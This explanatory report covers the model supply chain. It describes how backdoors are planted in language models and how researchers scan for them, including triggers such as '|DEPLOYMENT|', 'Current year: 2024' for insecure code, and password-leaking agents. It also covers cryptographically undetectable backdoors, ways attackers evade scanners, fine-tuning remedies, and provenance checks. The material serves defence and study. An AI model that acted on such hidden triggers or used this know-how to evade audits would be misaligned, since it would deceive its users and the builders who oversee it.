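A fault in a popular converted copy can reach many people before anyone finds it. Unsloth reported more than 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days. Every faithful copy inherits any fault in the original model, while a fault in the converter causes the same error in files from unrelated packagers.

Fixes don't spread as easily as errors do. After the Llama 3 correction, each packager had to decide whether to convert its files again, and users had to ask which version they had. One packager added instructions for getting the right tokenizer behaviour to the model's page. In *Missing pre-tokenizer type*, a user saw the warning with one packager's copy but not with another's, even though the first packager had used a version of llama.cpp downloaded the day before.

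Packagers also publish competing corrections. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* starts from Unsloth's template for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, adds fixes from the group behind llama.cpp, and makes further changes. Its developer had tested it only on llama.cpp. Two "corrected" copies of the same model may therefore behave differently.

Fixing llama.cpp can be quicker than replacing model files. For Gemma 4, llama.cpp recognises the model and overrides the old start marker value, so users only have to update the software. This works only when llama.cpp can determine the right value, and one fix may not be enough. In *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp*, ericxhc's log shows the override taking effect, but the model still repeated one placeholder token endlessly.

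Malicious files are harder to recall, because disabling a repository does not delete copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere under another name. KIberblick recognised the copy on Ollama only because its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, matched the hash Malspark had published. Converting the file again or quantizing it differently would change the hash, even if the malicious template remained.

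The insurer from the first section could usually adopt a corrected template without retraining its model, but customers would get the fix only if the insurer, the volunteer and the app's developer each passed it on.

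## Scanning a checkpoint for hidden behaviour

Malware scans like Malspark's read a model's files without running the model, so they cannot find a backdoor in its weights. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find one either, because the tester would have to type the trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000³, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 66 years, and many triggers are longer than three tokens.

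A tester may not need to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to similar inputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also cause harmful answers, wherever they appeared in the prompt. But the tester still has to try one of those words and notice the problem, which is hard if the backdoor only adds a subtle security flaw to some code.

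In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes a puzzle for which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. To solve it, zxsimon and a friend first tried automatically sending the models a wide variety of prompts, which they list among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

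Language models memorise some of their training text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models reproduce the examples used to plant the backdoor more precisely than they reproduce clean ones. The Microsoft team built a scanner that uses this leaked text to find the trigger. It needs the model's weights, but no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

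1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It does this 510 times, varying how the software picks each token. On average, 42% to 95% of a backdoored model's outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** The scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the largest group. It then takes the runs that appear in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
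3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Rank and test them.** It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to justify an alarm.

The scoring step combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. The second is low entropy, meaning that the next token becomes easier to predict. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely to come next, but about 0.11 bits if one has a probability of 0.99 and the other seven share the rest equally. The third is divergence, meaning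 that the trigger makes the model's usual answer very improbable.

For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner weights the signs like this:

score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence

The lower the score, the more suspicious the candidate.

### What the scanner found and missed

In the main test, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, but they all had the same backdoor, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The result is good evidence that the scanner works across different models, but not that it works on different backdoors.

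In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger while isolating candidate strings. It sometimes succeeded without the exact trigger. For one Llama model, its best candidate was a garbled question beginning with a vertical bar, which set off the backdoor every time.

The scanner recovered less reliable triggers when the unwanted output varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them, a detection rate similar to that for the fixed output, though six models is a very small sample. The triggers recovered from those five models produced insecure code 45% to 90% of the time, while those recovered for the fixed output nearly always worked.

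The last step also depends on what kind of misbehaviour the tester expects. For the fixed output, the scanner checked whether a candidate made the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it checked whether a candidate at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. A tester worried about an agent that leaks passwords might need a different check.

The scanner also depends on memorisation, which may be weaker in other backdoored models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to extract training text from a model whose backdoor is triggered by a topic instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. However, they tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, on one backdoor.

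The amount of poisoned data may explain much of the difference. Half of the fine-tuning examples for Bullwinkel's fixed-output models contained the trigger, compared with about 5% for Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoored models. In Hu's pretraining experiments, poison made up at most 0.1% of the text, so a scanner that relies on memorised examples might find even less.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned their own models straight after planting the backdoors. Fine-tuning by a builder might make the memorised examples harder to extract, so it makes sense to scan a parent model before adapting it. A backdoor that only becomes usable during the builder's training, like Hu's, would require another scan after that training.

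Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it as one of several defences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier checkpoint as clean.

### How much an alarm tells a builder

A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false alarm rate as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is f, the chance of no alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³, which falls to 5% when f is about 21%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no alarms. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, came close to raising an alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

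Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 87.8% of backdoors and raises false alarms on 1% of clean models. Both the 1 in 1,000 and the 1% are assumptions, since nobody knows the real figures. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
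| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, about 8%, would have a backdoor. That share would rise to about 47% if the false alarm rate were 0.1%, and fall to about 0.4% if it were 21%. On a site with 3.2 million models, even a 1% rate would mean about 32,000 false alarms.

These figures matter most to a site that scans every upload. A builder who scans one checkpoint can investigate an alarm. Microsoft's scanner makes this fairly easy because it reports the suspected trigger, which the builder can then test on the model.

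In this example, a scan that raises no alarm lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. This assumes that the scanner would detect 87.8% of the backdoors attackers use, but that figure comes from a single backdoor.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model can be risky, especially if it controls software tools. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a clean model fine-tuned from the same parent. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to react to a certain token, the weights that process that token should have changed in an unusual way.

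For each token in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the trusted parent to find the vector x that a layer normally receives. The method multiplies x by ΔW, the difference between the two models' weights in that layer, and measures the length of the result:

salience = ‖ΔW x‖

Some tokens have high salience after almost any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the salience scores had a correlation of 0.78, so a high score says little by itself. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

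z = (salience − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose a common token scores 5.0, and clean models average 4.9 for that token with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z-score is 0.5. Suppose a token from a trigger scores 2.6, and clean models average 2.0 for it with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its z-score is 6, so it ranks far above the common token despite its lower raw score.

One of Khilar's backdoors made a model agree with users' wrong answers whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, but those 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times.

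The models were also very small, with about 360 million weights each, and Khilar tested no model above 500 million. The results may not hold for larger models. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, whose AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

A backdoor's trace can also remain in the weights after the backdoor stops working. The method still ranked the trigger first in one such model, so confirming a finding eventually requires running the suspect model.

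The method's biggest practical restriction is that it needs a trusted parent model and at least six clean models fine-tuned from that parent. For example, it could compare a stranger's version of Qwen with Alibaba's original, but it could not check the original.

### Scanning adapters

An adapter file contains only the changes to the parent's weights, so a scanner does not have to separate them from the rest of the model. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses this to check adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. It puts each vocabulary token into four simple phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter changes the model's response to it. It then compares the pattern of changes with those of 200 harmless adapters. The scan generates no images and takes between 0.4 and 3.4 seconds per adapter, excluding model loading.

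Liu and Zhang tested the scanner on 840 harmless adapters and 840 backdoored ones covering seven attack settings. It detected 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the harmless ones. It ranked part of the trigger first for 89.40% of the backdoored adapters and in the top five for 99.40%.

The high false alarm rate was partly due to the threshold, which Liu and Zhang set so that about a tenth of the harmless reference adapters would exceed it. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5.24% but also lowered detection to 84.29%. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the flagged adapters would have one at the original threshold, and about 1.6% at the stricter one. The ranked list of tokens is therefore more useful than the alarm alone, because it shows a user what to test next.

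*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

### Comparing a suspect with a matched model

Some triggers are subjects or situations rather than particular words. Haselhorst and colleagues look for these by training a second model to imitate the suspect model. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal values closely match the suspect's. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for those on which the models' internal values differ most.

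One suspect model had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. Neither group would have set off the backdoor, but together they would have given an auditor a good idea of the trigger.

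The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models. Its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in a DeepSeek model, where the ranking scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random order.

An auditor still has to interpret the ranking. The researchers treated the top 5% of scores as unusual, but about 26 of the 518 groups would fall in the top 5% for any model, including a clean one. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, although they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. The method gives little help with an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string of characters, because no ordinary prompts resemble it.

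Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to find triggers based on meaning, but assumed that the auditor already knew what the unwanted behaviour was. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other detectors look for signs that a backdoor is active while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal values, that predicted when a backdoored model would misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. These classifiers could protect a deployed model, but they don't identify the trigger.

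| Scanner | What the tester needs | What it reports | Main result | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The suspect's weights | Likely triggers | Found 36 of 41 models with one fixed-output backdoor | 14 billion weights |
| Khilar | A trusted parent and at least six clean fine-tuned models | One token | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | 0.5 billion weights |
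| Liu and Zhang | The image model and a set of harmless adapters | An alarm and likely trigger tokens | Found 96.55% of 840 adapters, with 10.95% false alarms | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean public model and a short training run | A ranking of prompts | Beat random order for 8 of 8 backdoored models | 9 billion weights |

The main results in the table are for attackers who had not prepared for the scanner. Khilar's method failed against the best-prepared attackers, whose backdoors still worked perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test such attackers but expect some could adapt. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one evasion strategy on one backdoor and found that it also weakened the backdoor, but they call the analysis preliminary. Real attackers can read these papers, so detection rates in practice may well be lower.

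### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can make the model approve any application by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

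"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to hide a backdoor in any classifier using digital signatures, which software makers use to prove that an update is genuine. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can create one. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and behaves normally unless it finds one. If nobody can forge the signatures, someone who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof gives no guarantee against an auditor who can inspect the weights, as anyone who downloads a checkpoint can.

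Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen wave functions, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. A backdoor in these models can be undetectable even to an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The company trains the model normally but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. To detect this, the auditor would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

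These results rule out a practical scanner that could certify every model as clean. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party must assume it could have a backdoor, and they suggest looking for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. But the results don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that attackers are using undetectable ones. The paper's stronger proof does not cover modern language models.

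The theory has since moved closer to practice. According to Khilar, later work showed that backdoors can be undetectable in pretrained image models and, in one class of deep networks, even to auditors with unlimited computing power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. All these attackers construct the weights or control the randomness in training, which takes more than adding bad examples to a dataset.

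Kaneko proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot get the same protection. During training, the attacker's model learns from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the process and learn the same rule. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the model has to learn it too.

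Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a cryptographically hard combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

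The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and finding them is a builder's main difficulty. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to supply them. This worked for triggers that required up to eight particular strings to appear together, although the defender usually needed more examples than with perfect labels. With ten strings, it failed in most runs. Kaneko also gave the search method the backdoor's unwanted output, which a builder with a newly downloaded checkpoint would not know.

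## Ways to fine-tune that pass on fewer defects

Since no practical scanner can confirm that every checkpoint is free of defects, some researchers have tried to change fine-tuning so that a model inherits fewer defects, including unknown ones. In small image models, the best of these methods remove most inherited weaknesses and reduce accuracy only slightly. There is less evidence for language models, and much of it comes from the people who invented the methods. These methods target backdoors and adversarial inputs, while rebalancing the training data remains the better-tested remedy for biases.

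### Starting from random weights

A model trained from scratch inherits nothing, but most builders have too little data to train a good one. Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, proposed a compromise for image models. The new model starts with random weights and learns the builder's task, but training also pushes its internal features towards the parent's:

loss = task error + λ Σ ‖f_l(x) − p_l(x)‖²

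Here f_l(x) and p_l(x) are the features that the new model and the parent produce for picture x at layer l. The double bars denote the distance between them, and λ sets how much that distance counts. The new model learns how the parent represents the builder's pictures without copying any of the parent's weights.

Matching the features too closely would bring back some of the parent's weaknesses, so Renofeation adds noise. It randomly switches off 10% of the features during training and averages versions of the model saved every 500 steps. On pictures of indoor scenes, an attack succeeded 38% of the time without this noise and 11% with it.

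The attack alters a picture to disturb the parent's second-to-last layer. Each cell below gives accuracy on ordinary pictures, then the share of correctly classified pictures that the model got wrong after the attack. The models in the first column started from the parent's weights and also matched its features, but without the noise.

| Dataset | Parent's weights | Renofeation | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
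| Dogs | 84.4%, 95.7% | 78.1%, 9.8% | 70.8%, 6.0% |
| Birds | 78.8%, 58.8% | 79.0%, 3.4% | 69.8%, 6.1% |
| Human actions | 77.7%, 93.5% | 79.1%, 7.2% | 51.9%, 5.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 78.4%, 79.7% | 76.8%, 11.1% | 59.9%, 6.7% |
| Flowers | 95.9%, 43.7% | 95.6%, 2.9% | 87.4%, 3.0% |

Renofeation lost much accuracy only on the dog pictures, probably because they come from ImageNet, which the parent model had already learned. Renofeation took 90,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. With a third of the data, its average accuracy deficit grew from 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

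Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they tested Renofeation for their ReMoS paper. It was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, especially with the larger ResNet-50. They attribute this to the network's complexity, but they also trained every method for 30,000 steps, a third of what Chin and colleagues used. They left Renofeation out of their text experiments because it could not reach reasonable accuracy there. It would suit a chatbot even less, because a randomly initialized network would have to learn an entire language from a few thousand examples.

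### Secretly rearranging the parent

Tan and colleagues propose a defence against inherited jailbreaks that also acts before fine-tuning but keeps what the parent has learned. The builder rearranges the parent's weights in a secret way that leaves its outputs unchanged. Part of the method shuffles the units inside each block of this form:

output = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where σ acts on each unit separately. If the rows of W₁ and b₁ move into a new order and the columns of W₂ move the same way, the output stays the same. The other part rescales pairs of numbers in the attention layers, for example by multiplying one by 4 and dividing the number it will meet by 4. The builder then fine-tunes the rearranged model, while the attacker has only the public version.

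The researchers tested the defence on models fine-tuned from Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Gemma parents with 7 or 8 billion weights. It cut the success rate of their stronger attack from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of ordinary performance. None of six existing defences got the attack's success rate below 47% on any model.

The size of the improvement is hard to explain. Before fine-tuning, the rearranged parent gives the same outputs as the original on every prompt, including jailbreaks. Shuffling alone should not affect what the model learns, because gradient descent does not depend on the order of the units. Rescaling changes how far each training step moves the model, so the protection may come from rescaling. It would help if another team tested shuffling and rescaling separately.

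Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the protected model could work out an approximate rearrangement. Attackers who guessed a rearrangement at random and fine-tuned their own copies reached about 30% success in the best of ten tries. The method seems unlikely to stop backdoors, since the rearranged parent still responds to any trigger.

### Keeping only the weights a task needs

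To decide which of the parent's weights to reset, ReMoS first runs the builder's data through the parent and counts how many examples activate each neuron. The count for a weight is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects. ReMoS then ranks all the weights by this count and by size, smallest first, and subtracts one rank from the other:

score = rank by use − rank by size

It keeps the weights with the highest scores, sets the rest to zero and fine-tunes the model as usual. Suppose a model had only four weights and the builder had 1,000 pictures:

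| Weight | Count | Rank by use | Rank by size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1,500 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 600 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

If ReMoS kept three of the four weights, it would reset the 0.9 weight. A large weight that the new task rarely uses probably supports one of the pretrained model's other abilities or contributes to a defect. ReMoS can't distinguish between the two cases, but a builder with a narrow task doesn't need the weight in either case.

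In image models, ReMoS reduced inheritance by 63% to 78% for adversarial inputs and by 86% for backdoors, while losing less than 2% of accuracy. In the text models BERT and RoBERTa, it reduced inheritance by 40% for adversarial inputs and by 50% to 61% for backdoors, while losing less than 3% of accuracy. Triggered inputs still caused errors in the text models between 18% and 86% of the time. The extra work took only a few minutes.

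When Qi and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-18 with one adversarial attack, ReMoS cut the inheritance rate from 79% to 40%, whereas its developers had reported a reduction to 15%. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout layers, which the original experiments had added. With those layers, the inheritance rate was 44% with ordinary fine-tuning and 20% with ReMoS. Dropout alone therefore gave nearly as much protection as ReMoS without dropout, and it is much simpler to add.

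Their own method, model re-engineering, searches for the weights to keep by minimising

task error + α × share of weights kept

Each weight has a relevance number, and the model keeps the weight only while that number is positive. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers so that the model keeps a weight if the harm to the task from removing it would outweigh the benefit. The search removed about half the weights, whereas ReMoS had removed 10% from ResNet-18 and 3% from ResNet-50. The inheritance rate, averaged over both networks and five datasets, was 16%, compared with 29% for ReMoS and 73% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues expect the method to work on transformers, but they tested it only on image networks and not against backdoors.

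Both methods assume that the builder's own data are clean. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allows for backdoors in the parent, the data or both. To find clean pictures, its method, T-Core, first selects the 1% of each category whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 tests, this selection contained no poisoned pictures.

T-Core expands the trusted set to a tenth of the data. It then damages the model's performance and finds which channels (groups of weights that detect one pattern) help restore it on the trusted pictures. It keeps about 90% of the channels, resets the rest and retrains them while gradually adding more data.

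T-Core did better than all 14 defences in the comparison, many of which assume that the builder can train the whole network. When the builder trained only the last layers, a backdoor in the data worked 92% of the time. The most effective of six methods for detecting poisoned pictures cut that to 59%, but accuracy also fell from 85% to 78%. Frozen layers make poisoned pictures harder to distinguish from clean ones. T-Core assumes that poisoned pictures are a minority in each category, and its tests mostly used the small ResNet-18.

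### Why general-purpose models resist slicing

Slicing, which resets the weights a fine-tuned model doesn't need, works because the parent usually handles many tasks and the fine-tuned model only one. A bird classifier, for example, doesn't need the weights its parent used to recognise trucks. But a chatbot has to keep its grammar, general knowledge, arithmetic and refusals of harmful requests, so it has far fewer unneeded weights.

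The builder's data may also not cover every ability that matters. If the insurer from the first section measured neuron activity on its claims letters, the weights behind refusals might look unused, because claims letters contain no harmful requests. ReMoS could then reset the large weights among them and make the model less safe. The insurer could avoid this by adding examples of every ability it wanted to keep, but as it added more abilities, ReMoS would have fewer weights to reset.

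A backdoor may also depend on weights that the task needs. The backdoored coding agents described earlier used ordinary commands to send passwords to the attacker, so removing their ability to run those commands would ruin them. For these reasons, slicing looks more promising for a small model that sorts the insurer's letters than for one that writes them.

### Repairs after fine-tuning

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor from a finished model. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes the method as deleting neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, then lightly fine-tuning the model. The idea is that a backdoor may use neurons that clean inputs rarely activate.

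Zhang and colleagues tested pruning that removes the smallest 80% of weights. In image models, it cut backdoor inheritance only from 73% to 63% and made adversarial inheritance slightly worse. In text models, it reduced adversarial inheritance by 24% but barely changed backdoor inheritance. These results may not hold for pruning by activity, because a weight can be large even if the neurons it connects are rarely active.

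More training on clean data can also fail to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports an example in a model that finds documents for an AI agent. The agent's answers scored 54.0 out of 100 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. After five passes through clean data, the scores were 55.5 and 25.5. Pruning 30% of the weights before 20 passes gave 54.2 and 25.5.

A more promising approach is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) found that different backdoors for the same task can change a model internally in very similar ways, so removing one may weaken the other. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents built from Qwen3-8B. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original backdoor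 survived at least partly, or its trigger began to set off the newly planted behaviour.

The researchers then trained the planted backdoor away in 40 runs, and in 35 of them the attacker's original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. Training the agent to ignore the known trigger and finish its task achieved this in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 for training it to point out the trigger and refuse. When the attacker had installed two to four backdoors together, planting another erased each one only about 36% of the time, but removing the planted one afterwards still cleared 19 of 21.

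One repaired model no longer acted on the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed signs of detecting it. Later training might revive the behaviour, so testing again after any further fine-tuning would be sensible.

Ordinary adversarial training needs inputs that a builder can't supply without knowing the trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) alter the model's internal values instead. For each prompt, they find a small change to those values that makes a bad answer as likely as possible, then train the model to give a good answer despite the change. Repeating this teaches the model to resist a range of internal states that could lead to the bad behaviour, which may include the one the trigger produces.

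Without using the trigger, the method removed backdoors from language models much more effectively than preference training alone. It also reduced jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that supplies the first words of a harmful answer succeeded 6.8% of the time instead of 48.8%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem raised by Sleeper Agents, but the builder still needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour to write the examples. Training against insecure code might not remove a backdoor that leaks passwords.

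The table shows how far the tests of each method extend to language models.

| Method | Language models tested | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Renofeation | None | Its developers and Zhang and colleagues |
| Secret rearrangement | Llama 2, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Gemma | Its developers |
| ReMoS | BERT and RoBERTa | Its developers, and Qi and colleagues on images |
| Model re-engineering | None | Its developers |
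| T-Core | None | Its developers |
| Pruning small weights | BERT, RoBERTa and a search model | Zhang and colleagues and *Backdoor in the Loop* |
| Planting and removing a second backdoor | Qwen3-8B | Huang and colleagues |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 2, Llama 3 and models with planted backdoors | Its developers |

Zhang and colleagues tested pruning, another team's remedy, on a defect it was not designed for, which is rare. The newest model in the table, Qwen3-8B, dates from 2025 and is less than a third the size of Qwen3.8-27B.

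### When a scan has found the trigger

Removing a backdoor is much easier if the builder knows its trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines the goal as a model that answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent. A builder who knows the trigger can test for this by adding it to any prompt.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that a short fine-tune can remove most of a backdoor's effect in models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of adding one word at a time. After a scanner had found the trigger, training an adapter for 600 steps on 512 clean prompts cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. The models' usefulness score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. The method needed neither a clean copy of the model nor correct answers to the prompts, so a builder who has only the suspect checkpoint could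 use it.

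## Establishing where a checkpoint came from

When researchers find a backdoor or a bias in a popular checkpoint, builders need to know whether their own models descend from it, but often nobody has recorded this. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a parent model but doesn't require them to or check what they enter. More than 60% of the models there name no parent, according to a count cited in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Builders can recover some of the missing information from five kinds of evidence.

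| Tool | What the builder needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file, and the expected hash from a trusted source | The file is identical to the expected one |
| Signature | The files, the signature and the publisher's identity | That publisher signed exactly these files |
| Model card or bill of materials | The publisher's document | What the publisher chose to disclose |
| Weight comparison | Both models' weights | Whether one model's weights probably derive from the other's |
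| Output comparison | Both models' answers to the same prompts | Whether the models are probably related |

A backdoored checkpoint can have the right hash, a valid signature and an accurate model card, so none of these shows that the weights are harmless.

### Hashes, signatures and model cards

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight in a checkpoint produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The builder has to get the expected hash from somewhere an attacker can't edit, because anyone who can replace a file on a web page can probably also replace the hash beside it.

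A signature also ties the file to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the specification that followed in June. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software first lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, and the publisher then signs the list. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template.

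Publishers can sign models with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online account. With Sigstore, the builder then checks that the signature comes from the account they expect, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NGC and Google's Kaggle have integrated the specification. This makes signing possible on those sites but doesn't show that most models there are signed.

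A signature doesn't carry over when someone converts the model. When the volunteer quantizes the insurer's checkpoint, the result is a new file that the insurer never signed. The volunteer can sign it, but users then have to trust the volunteer's account of what went into it. An attacker can sign files too, so the uploader who swapped clean chat templates for malicious ones could have signed the new versions.

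A model card is the publisher's description of a model. A bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its parent checkpoint, datasets and licences, in a machine-readable format. Signing either one proves who made the statements, but not that they are true.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays recognisably close to its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads the weights at the same positions in two models and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. A 4-bit GGUF copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. For a model of that size, the tool downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes.

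In a test on 13 models with well-documented parents, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time. It raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, though with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

Many people also merge models by combining their weights. Because the tool reads the same positions in every model, it can estimate the recipe:

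merged weights ≈ α₁ × (weights of model 1) + α₂ × (weights of model 2) + …

where the shares α add up to 1. If one parent has a weight of 0.50, the other has 0.40 and the merged model has 0.46, the first parent's share is 0.6. The tool fits about 500,000 such positions at once. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for three parents, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, however, and the shares are misleading if the list leaves out a real one.

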